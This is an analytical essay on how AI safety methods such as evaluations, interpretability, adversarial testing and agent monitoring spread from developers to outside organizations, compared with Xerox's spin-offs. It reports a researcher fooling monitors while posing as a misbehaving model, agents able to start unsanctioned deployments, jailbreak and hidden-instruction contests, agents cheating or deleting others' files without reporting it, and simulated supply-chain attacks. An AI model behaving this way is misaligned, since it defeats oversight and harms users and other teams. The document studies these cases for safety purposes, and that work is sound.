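|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range METR trusts |

METR did not consider any of these figures robust. It still concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research, but it based this on the long-term trend and on other test scores, which OpenAI supplied.

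METR has also begun to examine how AI companies use models internally. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited written reasoning. METR asked whether these models, acting as agents, could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It judged that they plausibly could start a small one but could not protect it against a determined effort to shut it down.

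In a related exercise, a METR researcher spent three weeks inside Anthropic playing a misbehaving model. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the researcher disabled or fooled existing monitors with modest effort. But the monitors would have caught the plan almost immediately if they had also been reading the researcher's notes, as they can read a model's reasoning. METR and Redwood Research, another safety organization, found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring in a similar exercise there.

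#### Access and its terms

METR needs cooperation from the companies it assesses because outsiders can't test an unreleased model or see a company's internal records. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 published model evaluations. Twelve were done in partnership with developers. The other three covered models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba, which had made the models' weights available for anyone to download.

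The terms of access have varied a great deal, even within 2026.

| Assessment | What METR received | What the company could do |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier Risk Report, February to March | Internal models and private information from four companies | Withdraw without any public notice, or redact its own information, but not block the report |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, June | The model, its raw reasoning and OpenAI's answers to questions | Review the report and withhold approval |
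| AI research at Anthropic, October | Extensive private information | Redact private information, though METR could disclose that it had done so |

METR said OpenAI's review in June did not change METR's conclusions. It also warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight, because OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on private information. In the Frontier Risk Report, METR acknowledged that its need for good relations with companies had affected its judgement. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that it could not firmly defend and that mattered little to the main question.

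In October 2026, Anthropic went further than the earlier arrangements. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), it announced that a METR team would receive access similar to an employee's. The team's six members got company equipment and desks in Anthropic's offices, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

More access did not let the public see more of the evidence. Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), saying that the information could help other developers move faster. METR was free to publish its overall conclusions about risk, but readers mostly have to trust its account of how it reached them.

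#### Who pays, and what developers do with the results

Donors supply most of METR's money. In August 2026 it reported commitments of about $71 million over the previous six months. The donors it names include the Audacious Project, several foundations and the British government's AI Security Institute. METR also earns a small amount advising the European AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees the most capable models. It takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of the leading ones, but it accepts significant free use of their models.

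Anthropic is also trying an arrangement in which companies pay. Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build up such evaluations, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Accenture's AI subsidiary, Faculty, will test models and their safeguards from inside Anthropic. Anthropic acknowledges there is no settled way to fund independent evaluation.

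Developers have let METR contradict them in public. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of catastrophe from its models automating research. METR (2026) reviewed the report that May and found that it did not adequately support this conclusion. METR's objection to Anthropic's next report, in August, was milder. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk had been low in July, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's own early warning threshold.

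These reviews are good evidence that developers use METR's services, since the companies had to give METR private material for the reviews. Outsiders have a harder time telling how much the findings affect which models a company releases, or when.

METR has probably had a broader influence through company policies. It helped develop the idea that a developer should decide in advance which safeguards it will need once a model reaches a given level of capability. By February 2025, eight companies, including Amazon, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, had published safety policies for their most advanced models. According to METR, many of these policies build on its idea, and at least one government unit uses Hawk, software that METR wrote for running large numbers of tests and released for anyone to use.

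### Interpretability

Interpretability researchers study what happens inside a model, whereas human feedback and capability tests work with its outputs. Much of the early work on interpretability came from Chris Olah and his colleagues at Google and OpenAI, and later at Anthropic, which Olah helped found. University researchers and other laboratories also contributed, and most published their methods.

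At each word, a language model's internal state is a long list of numbers. A single number usually responds to many unrelated things, so reading the list directly reveals little. One widely used tool, the sparse autoencoder, translates the list x into a much longer list of features, f, most of which are zero at any moment. It then tries to rebuild the original list from the features. Training makes the following sum as small as possible:

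‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ,

where x̂ is the rebuilt list and no feature can be negative. The first term keeps the features accurate. The second keeps most of them at zero, and a larger λ makes it count for more.

Researchers look at the passages that activate a feature and guess what it represents. To check, they turn the feature up or down and see whether the model's output changes as expected. In 2024 Anthropic turned up a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, and its model mentioned the bridge in answers to almost any question. The same method could in principle reveal that a model was planning to deceive its users, if researchers knew which features to look for.

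Goodfire, founded in 2024, set out to sell this kind of work. According to Goodfire, its chief executive, Eric Ho, had founded RippleMatch, a company that used AI for recruiting. He left because he was worried about catastrophic risks from AI, and spent a year looking for a way to help. Dan Balsam, the chief technology officer, also came from RippleMatch. The third founder, Tom McGrath, had worked on interpretability at Google DeepMind.

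Goodfire's money has come from venture capital, in three rounds totaling $207 million. It raised $7 million in 2024 and $50 million in 2025. Menlo Ventures led the 2025 round and Anthropic took part, according to Goodfire's *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research*. In February 2026 it raised another $150 million at a valuation of $1.25 billion, according to SiliconANGLE's *Goodfire raises $150M in funding to enhance its AI interpretability platform* (2026). These amounts reflect investors' hopes for the company more than its sales.

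Goodfire's main product seems to have changed. In 2025 it was Ember, a platform that let programmers find and adjust features in a model. By February 2026 Goodfire described a "model design environment" that it used for its own research and for joint work with customers. The company offered to draw insights from models and their data, improve the models' behavior and monitor them in use.

Some of this may be the same software under a new name. But if Goodfire's staff now do much of the work alongside each customer, the company has moved in the opposite direction from Adobe, which gave up complete systems to license one component. Customers may need this help for now, because a list of features is of little use to them if they don't know how to interpret it.

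Most of the evidence about Goodfire's customers comes from people with a stake in the company. Work-Bench, one of its investors, names Microsoft, the Mayo Clinic and the Arc Institute, a biology research organization, as partners, but doesn't say which of them pay. Work-Bench also credits Goodfire with halving the rate at which a language model produced made-up information, and with discovering a new class of biological markers for Alzheimer's disease by studying the internal workings of an AI model of biology.

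When the Arc Institute released Evo 2, a model trained on DNA, in 2025, it confirmed that it had worked with Goodfire to find out which biological features the model had learned. This is better evidence than an investor's list, but it concerns scientific use rather than safety. Two of the three named partners work in biology or medicine, where customers may want to learn something new from a model whether or not the model is dangerous.

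OpenAI's interest had more to do with safety. After its AI caused security breaches inside and outside the company in the summer of 2026, its leaders spoke several times with Goodfire, according to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’*. The price in the headline is at least four times Goodfire's valuation in February. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* says the talks covered a possible acquisition or partnership, and that OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in Nick Cammarata's work. Cammarata had worked on interpretability with Olah at OpenAI before he joined Goodfire, so OpenAI was considering paying for a former employee's expertise.

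The talks show that OpenAI, a leading developer, took Goodfire's work seriously, but not that OpenAI had used it to explain the breaches or would have found the cause sooner with Goodfire's tools.

### Testing by attack

Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, and attackers look for wording that gets around the refusals. Until 2023 people mostly searched by hand. That year Andy Zou, Zico Kolter, Matt Fredrikson and colleagues, most of them at Carnegie Mellon University, automated the search in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. Their program looked for text that would make a model more likely to comply when added to a request. The same text often worked for many requests, and some of it also worked on commercial models whose internals the researchers could not see. The team warned the developers before publishing.

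An attack of this kind becomes a safety method when a developer uses it to find weaknesses before someone else does. Zou, Kolter and Fredrikson founded Gray Swan, a Pittsburgh company that tests AI systems this way and sells software to protect them. It also runs the Arena, a series of public contests in which people try to make anonymous models misbehave. Contestants either try to get forbidden help directly or hide instructions in material that an AI agent will read while working.

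The contests give Gray Swan a large supply of newly invented attacks for its tests. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports that the company has held 19 contests since September 2024 and paid more than $1 million in prizes. In the November 2026 contest, 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages to 26 models. Their attacks succeeded 157,308 times, or on 2.8 percent of attempts, but only 1,179 of the contestants had any success.

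A low success rate per attempt offers less protection if an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 2.8 percent chance of success, an attacker would have about an even chance of succeeding at least once in 25 attempts. Against the model that was hardest to break, where 0.3 percent of attempts succeeded, the same odds would take about 230 attempts. Real attempts aren't independent, since some people are much better at this than others and contestants learn from their failures.

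Gray Swan launched the tracker on December 1, 2026. It covers 17 benchmarks and has reports on 78 models. The company writes the tests, runs them on each new model and publishes every result. It keeps the test questions private, so that developers cannot train on them, even by accident.

One benchmark measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. It has 25 scenarios set in 11 environments, with five runs of each variant (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one scenario, a user asked an agent to free up space on a shared storage system. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using and did not report it.

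| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

OpenAI's good result contrasts with METR's finding in June that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more than any other public model it had tested with the same setup. The two organizations tested different models on different tasks, so both results can be right, and OpenAI may have greatly reduced the problem in five months. But METR also warned then that a sudden drop in visible misbehavior could mean a model had learned to avoid detection. That remains possible despite the tracker's low score, because the test counts only the cheating its graders notice.

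Gray Swan also has ties to the companies it ranks. Kolter joined OpenAI's board in August 2024, and AI developers have sponsored some of the contests. Gray Swan publishes a policy on its independence, but it keeps its questions private, so outsiders cannot easily repeat the tests to check whether these ties have affected the results.

The tracker is free, and anyone may reuse its charts and data. It probably helps Gray Swan attract business, much as Metcalfe's directory of network vendors was meant to show that 3Com had a market. Sponsors, including Britain's AI Security Institute, have helped pay for contests, and other customers buy testing or protective software. Gray Swan's revenue is not public, so it is hard to say which of these matters most.

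All the figures in the tracker, including the number of contestants and models, come from Gray Swan itself. However, Anthropic provided some evidence of uptake when it released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. Its announcement used a benchmark that Gray Swan had developed and run to compare how well several models resisted hidden instructions. Anthropic's model did best, which gave the company a reason to publish the comparison. A few days is too short a time to see whether developers will change their models because of the tracker or whether businesses will consult it before choosing one.

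### Which of the organizations are spin-offs

The table applies the three criteria from the survey of Xerox's ventures to the organizations that carried the safety methods to developers. It includes Anthropic because Dario Amodei and Tom Brown, who co-wrote the 2017 paper on human feedback, were among the OpenAI employees who left to found it.

| Organization | Technology from a parent? | Researcher left with it? | New legal entity? |
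|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Yes, from ARC | Yes, the evaluation team | Yes |
| Anthropic | Yes, partly from OpenAI | Yes | Yes |
| Gray Swan | Yes, largely from Carnegie Mellon | Partly; Kolter kept his university post | Yes |
| Goodfire | Mostly published work from several laboratories | McGrath had done related work at DeepMind | Yes |

METR is the clearest case of a spin-off. It left with its parent's approval, and the same people continued the same kind of work. Anthropic also qualifies, but it used human feedback to build models that compete with OpenAI's. None of the Xerox ventures in the six published cases competed so directly with its parent.

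Gray Swan counts as a spinoff if professors who start a company while keeping their university jobs count as having left. Universities often allow this, whereas Xerox's researchers normally had to choose between their jobs and a startup. Goodfire is better described as a company that drew on published work. Of its three founders, McGrath had worked at DeepMind, but the other two came from recruiting software, and the methods they started with had appeared in papers from several organizations.

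Publication also changed what the new organizations needed from the old ones. Metcalfe needed a license from Xerox before 3Com could sell Ethernet equipment. Goodfire could start from research that Anthropic and others had published, and it was free to hire people who knew how to extend it. Anthropic still got a share of Goodfire by investing in 2025, whereas Xerox did not get a share of 3Com or Adobe.

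## Whether safety methods need a different organization from the team that made them

Xerox did not need a new company for every invention. The laser printer suited its copier business, but Ethernet cards for other firms' computers did not. The finding therefore makes most sense as a claim that a technology needs another organization when its parent's business model cannot use it and another business model can. Chesbrough and Rosenbloom advise research managers to experiment with business models as well as technology, which a large firm can do without anyone leaving. They don't tell companies to spin off every technology that fits badly.

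An AI developer makes money by selling access to its models. It can therefore fit a safety method into its business if the method makes the models more useful, as training on human feedback did. It has much less commercial reason to adopt a method that delays a release or mainly protects people who aren't customers.

### Monitoring coding agents under two business models

Coding agents are AI systems that write and run programs with little supervision. To make them safer, a company can use a monitor, usually a second AI model, to read what an agent does and score how suspicious each action looks. If the score passes a threshold, the monitor blocks the action or alerts a person.

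Developers monitor agents that work inside their own companies. Apollo Research, which tests whether AI models scheme against their users, offers other companies a monitor called Watcher. Apollo was a nonprofit project until January 2026, when it became a public benefit corporation, whose directors must consider a stated public purpose as well as shareholders' returns. Apollo Research (2026) explained that demand for its work was growing and would be hard to meet as a nonprofit. The new company bought the project's intellectual property at a price an outside firm had assessed.

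The table applies the six functions of a business model to this method. Apollo has said which customers it wants first, but how it would charge them is a guess.

| Function | Inside an AI developer | In an outside firm |
|---|---|---|
| Value proposition | The developer can give its own agents more work with less risk of an unnoticed disaster | A customer can use any developer's agents and find out quickly when one does something dangerous |
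| Market and way of charging | The developer's staff, then its customers; the price of the model covers the cost | Companies that build or use advanced agents; perhaps a subscription |
| Steps and complementary assets | Engineers connect the monitor to internal systems; it needs the agent's unedited reasoning and people to review alerts | Customers install the software; the firm needs sales and support staff, and permission to read customers' work |
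| Costs and profit | Computing and reviewers' time; the return is an accident that doesn't happen | Computing, selling and support; the return is customers' fees |
| Value network | Few partners, apart from outside testers such as METR | Developers, who decide what the monitor can see; makers of coding tools; perhaps insurers |
| Competitive strategy | Advertise safer agents | Stay neutral between developers and learn from failures at many customers |

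Reviewing alerts can be the largest cost. Suppose a company's agents take a million actions a day, ten of them dangerous. A monitor that catches 90 percent of the dangerous actions and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of the harmless ones will raise about 1,009 alerts, only nine of them real. At five minutes each, the alerts would occupy more than ten full-time reviewers. Raising the alert threshold would save the company money, but the monitor would miss more dangerous actions. An outside firm would face similar pressure, because its customers notice every false alarm and may never hear about a miss.

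A developer seems better placed than an outside firm to monitor its own agents, because it can read their reasoning and change their training when the monitor finds a problem. But a bank might use agents from three developers. None of the three has much reason to build a good monitor for its rivals' agents, and the bank may not want a developer to judge its own. An outside firm would be in the position of Adobe, which could sell to Apple, IBM and Hewlett-Packard because it made no printers. So whether a safety method needs a separate organization can depend on how it is used.

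### The case for safety companies, and the objections

Lysander Mawby and Josh Landes argue in *AI Safety Needs Startups* that companies can spread safety methods further than research papers can. BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, published the essay. Both writers have an interest in this conclusion, since Mawby is building a safety company and Landes helped start the program for founders that Mawby attended.

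#### Revenue as feedback

Mawby and Landes call revenue a "reality check". They argue that a researcher on a grant can work for years on a problem that nobody has, while a company finds out when customers don't buy.

But customers pay for what protects them, and they would bear only a small part of the harm from a serious AI accident. Suppose the chance of an accident is 1 in 1,000 each year, and it would cost society $100 billion, of which the customer would pay $200 million. A monitor that halves the chance is worth $50 million a year to society but only $100,000 to the customer. *Why AI Safety should be for-profit?* (2026) also argues, less formally, that customers usually want to improve their own lives and don't much care whether a purchase improves the world.

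Marius Hobbhahn, Apollo's chief executive, replies in *The case for AGI safety products* (2026) that the two kinds of problem sometimes overlap. Controls that keep intruders away from a company's data would also restrict a misbehaving AI model, and engineers can adapt a good monitor from one kind of failure to another. He thinks safety products are a bad idea if lessons from today's customers don't carry over to much more capable systems. He considers monitoring the most promising case, but he acknowledged in January that nobody had yet verified this in practice.

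Governments can also create demand that customers would not. Illinois's SB 315 requires large developers to hire a third-party auditor every year to check whether they comply with its safety requirements, according to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026). Mawby and Landes argue that such laws become easier to pass once companies can buy what the laws require.

#### Capital and drift

Mawby and Landes cite an estimate that investors put roughly $190 billion of venture capital into AI in 2025. Flapping Airplanes, a young AI company, raised $180 million in a single round, about as much as some of the largest AI safety donors give in a year. A company can also attract staff by offering shares. Other supporters of safety startups add that investors may pay for expensive, speculative experiments that existing organizations avoid, and that successful founders can fund the next group.

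The money may change what the company does. Hobbhahn gives the example of a firm that sells safety tests to AI developers, who will pay more for tests of what their models can do and for training environments. Each step away from safety has a plausible excuse, such as that a bigger firm can afford more safety research.

Critics often point to Anthropic. *EA as a Moloch nobody chose* (2026) recalls that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted to build models close to the state of the art without racing ahead. By February 2026 the company was worth $380 billion and had been criticized for dropping from its safety policy what many had read as a commitment to pause under certain conditions. Defenders answer that Anthropic's position has let it argue effectively for limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. They also say that one company doesn't establish a pattern, and that nonprofits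 drift too, toward what their donors like.

Xerox's ventures make this objection stronger. 3Com, Adobe and SynOptics all did well after dropping their first plans for ones that earned more. Adobe never opened the print shops it had planned, and nobody minded. A safety company that follows the same advice could end up with a profitable product that does nothing for safety, and it would still count as a success by Chesbrough and Rosenbloom's standard.

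Apollo has tried to guard against this by reserving the third and sixth seats on its board for directors who may put the mission first. The board had three seats in January, so these directors will hold a third of the votes whether it stays at three or grows to six. They can object, but the other directors can outvote them on an ordinary majority vote.

#### Reach and the race between developers

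Most organizations that use AI don't build the models. Mawby and Landes compare this to a card payment, which passes through several firms, any of which can catch fraud. Safety companies could likewise add checks to the applications and office systems people use to access a model.

Aligned AI, a company that works on making AI systems follow human intentions, gave much the same reason for being a company. One founder used to ask the other how their research would get into the AI systems people were building. When he answered that DeepMind, OpenAI and similar companies would use it, she asked about everybody else. The founders expected to find buyers even without regulation, much as engineers buy design software because they want their bridges to stay up.

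However, wider use of safety methods could lead businesses to trust AI agents more and give them more power sooner, and developers may move faster while taking as much risk as before. A common reply is that money and national rivalry drive AI development, so withholding safety methods would do little to slow it. That seems right for any single startup, but it's less convincing for a method that removes the main obstacle to using AI in some dangerous field.

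*Technical AI Safety Research Plausibly Increases P(doom) Absent Vastly More Advocacy* describes another way this could happen ("P(doom)" is the probability of an AI catastrophe). Cautious developers could adopt safety methods made elsewhere and slow down, while reckless developers ignore those methods and take the lead.

Whether a safety method reduces overall risk depends on the size of this effect. In an invented example, a cautious developer has a 70 percent chance of leading the race and a 4 percent chance of causing a catastrophe if it leads. For a reckless developer, the figures are 30 percent and 10 percent, so the overall risk is 5.8 percent. If a method halves the cautious developer's risk but slows that developer down, the overall risk still falls unless the reckless developer's chance of leading rises above 47.5 percent. If the reckless developer adopts enough of the method to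 cut its own risk to 9 percent, that threshold rises to 54 percent. The essay concedes that even the worst developers may adopt outside research a little.

The argument therefore applies mainly to methods that slow developers down a lot, whoever supplies them. A company that makes a method cheap and easy to install may even weaken the argument, since a reckless developer is then more likely to adopt it.

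### Reasons to keep a method inside the developer

Only the developer can change how it trains its model. Anthropic has also argued since 2023 that safety researchers need to work on the most capable models. *Does progress in AI safety require progress in AI?* (2026) tested this claim on 477 papers and posts from 2019 to 2025. An AI model judged that only 2.7 percent had a central result that depended on the most capable models of its time. Another 32.9 percent had benefited from stronger models without needing them, and 64.4 percent had used weaker models or none.

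The study found that few results needed the best models, even when the author changed the scoring instructions to favor the opposite answer. The boundary between the other two groups is less certain because when the author scored ten papers by hand, only five of the scores matched the model's. The data also leave out unpublished work inside the developers, which probably depends most on their best models. Still, the study suggests that outsiders can invent many safety methods without special access, though not that they can apply those methods to a developer's newest model.

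Timing is another reason to work inside a developer. Apollo Research argued in September 2026 that tests of a finished model could not have caught problems like the July break-in at Hugging Face, which arose much earlier in development. A team with access throughout training could look for them sooner. Apollo proposed placing outside evaluators within the developer, with the same access as employees, and Anthropic has since done this with METR. People who need to work inside a developer therefore don't necessarily have to be employed by it.

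Developers can also have legitimate reasons not to publish safety research. *On closed-door AI safety research* notes that a published test may end up in a model's training data, a published attack may help criminals, and papers take time to write. But when developers don't publish, outside researchers have to guess what they already know, and a developer with lower standards may never learn of a method that its competitor uses.

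### Work for nonprofits and public bodies

*Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, by Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, proposes criteria for deciding who should design tests of AI models. Developers' expertise and access keep costs down, but developers benefit when their own models look safe. An outside firm that needs repeat business from developers has a similar conflict of interest. Government may have to design tests that use classified information, for instance about biological weapons.

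A public body can also publish results that its subject would not have paid for. In September 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that, in simulations, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorized supply-chain attacks (tampering with software that others rely on) more often than earlier OpenAI models had. A firm that depended on OpenAI's fees would have had a reason to soften that finding. Some topics attract no fees. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* compared 186 reports by developers with 248 outside sources and found that developers reported little on matters such as bias and labor, and less over time on environmental impact. Hobbhahn likewise thinks that theoretical research and most work on AI governance belong in nonprofits, because the need for a product would divert researchers from that work.

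Nonprofit status doesn't guarantee independence, though. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* (2026) found that a small group of donors, companies and governments supplies much of the money for outside evaluators, and that some of it comes from developers those evaluators help assess. An audit law like Illinois's doesn't remove the conflict either, since the developer hires its own auditor. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* proposes that developers pay into a common fund instead, so that evaluators wouldn't depend on any one company for money.

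### How much developers take from outside

*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* also gives one of the few counts of outside work that developers use. It traced 519 evaluations from 75 system cards, the reports that developers publish about their models, to the organizations behind the evaluations. Developers had done 68 percent themselves, and about 166 came from outside. The count covers only what developers chose to disclose, and a disclosed evaluation may have had no effect on the model.

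Some outside ideas have spread without anyone selling them. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve companies with published safety policies in December 2025. Governments helped by persuading sixteen companies to promise such policies at a 2024 summit in Seoul. Monitoring may be another example. According to a reader's comment on *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, an earlier survey, the companies it covered had published no papers on AI control, the study of how to use AI systems safely even if they are untrustworthy. Anthropic and OpenAI now use this kind of monitoring on their own agents.

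Adoption is uneven, however. The Future of Life Institute's *Supporting External Safety Research* (2025) found grants and free computing for outside researchers at OpenAI, but no support at xAI or the Chinese developer Zhipu AI. This gives some weight to the worry that the developers who most need outside methods will adopt the fewest, although a developer that doesn't support outside researchers may still use their results.

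### Where the comparison with Xerox holds

Chesbrough and Rosenbloom could judge 3Com by its market value, but a safety method is meant to prevent harm, and prevented harm has no market price and is hard to observe. If an accident has a 1 percent chance of happening each year, a customer with a useless monitor has about a 90 percent chance of going ten years without one. A safety company could therefore grow rich on a method that doesn't work, whereas 3Com's customers knew at once whether their computers were connected.

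This difference can reverse the judgement of a business decision. Xerox gave up a lot of money when it licensed Ethernet for $1,000 and took no shares in 3Com. Volvo also gave up money when it let other carmakers use its patent on the three-point seatbelt. Mawby and Landes cite an estimate that the seatbelt has saved a million lives. For a safety method, a license that cheap may be the best possible outcome.

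3Com also needed little from Xerox once it had its license. But many safety methods need the developer's help every time someone uses them, because only the developer can retrain its model or open it to testers before release. Chesbrough notes that a spin-off's freedom to experiment can conflict with the need to coordinate with its parent. A firm that tests unreleased models needs both that freedom and coordination with the developer, whereas 3Com could choose freedom.

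The table applies the conditional to five kinds of safety method.

| Kind of method | Can the developer's business use it? | Can an outsider supply it without the developer's help? | Does the Xerox finding hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training that makes models more useful | Yes | Only for models with public weights | No; it can stay with the developer |
| Monitoring for businesses that use several developers' models | Only partly | Mostly | Yes, if customers can tell whether it works |
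| Interpretability tools | Partly | Only for models with public weights | Partly |
| Tests that could delay a release | Poorly | No | Only in part: another organization should run them, but it needs guaranteed access |
| Theory and other work without a buyer | Rarely | Yes | No; a nonprofit or university can do it, but a new business model won't pay for it |

The finding applies best to monitoring for businesses, where an outside firm has its own customers and can stay neutral between developers. Tests that could delay a release are the hardest case. The developer has little incentive to run them well, and an outside firm cannot sell them to anyone else without the developer's cooperation, which an evaluator like METR needs for each test.
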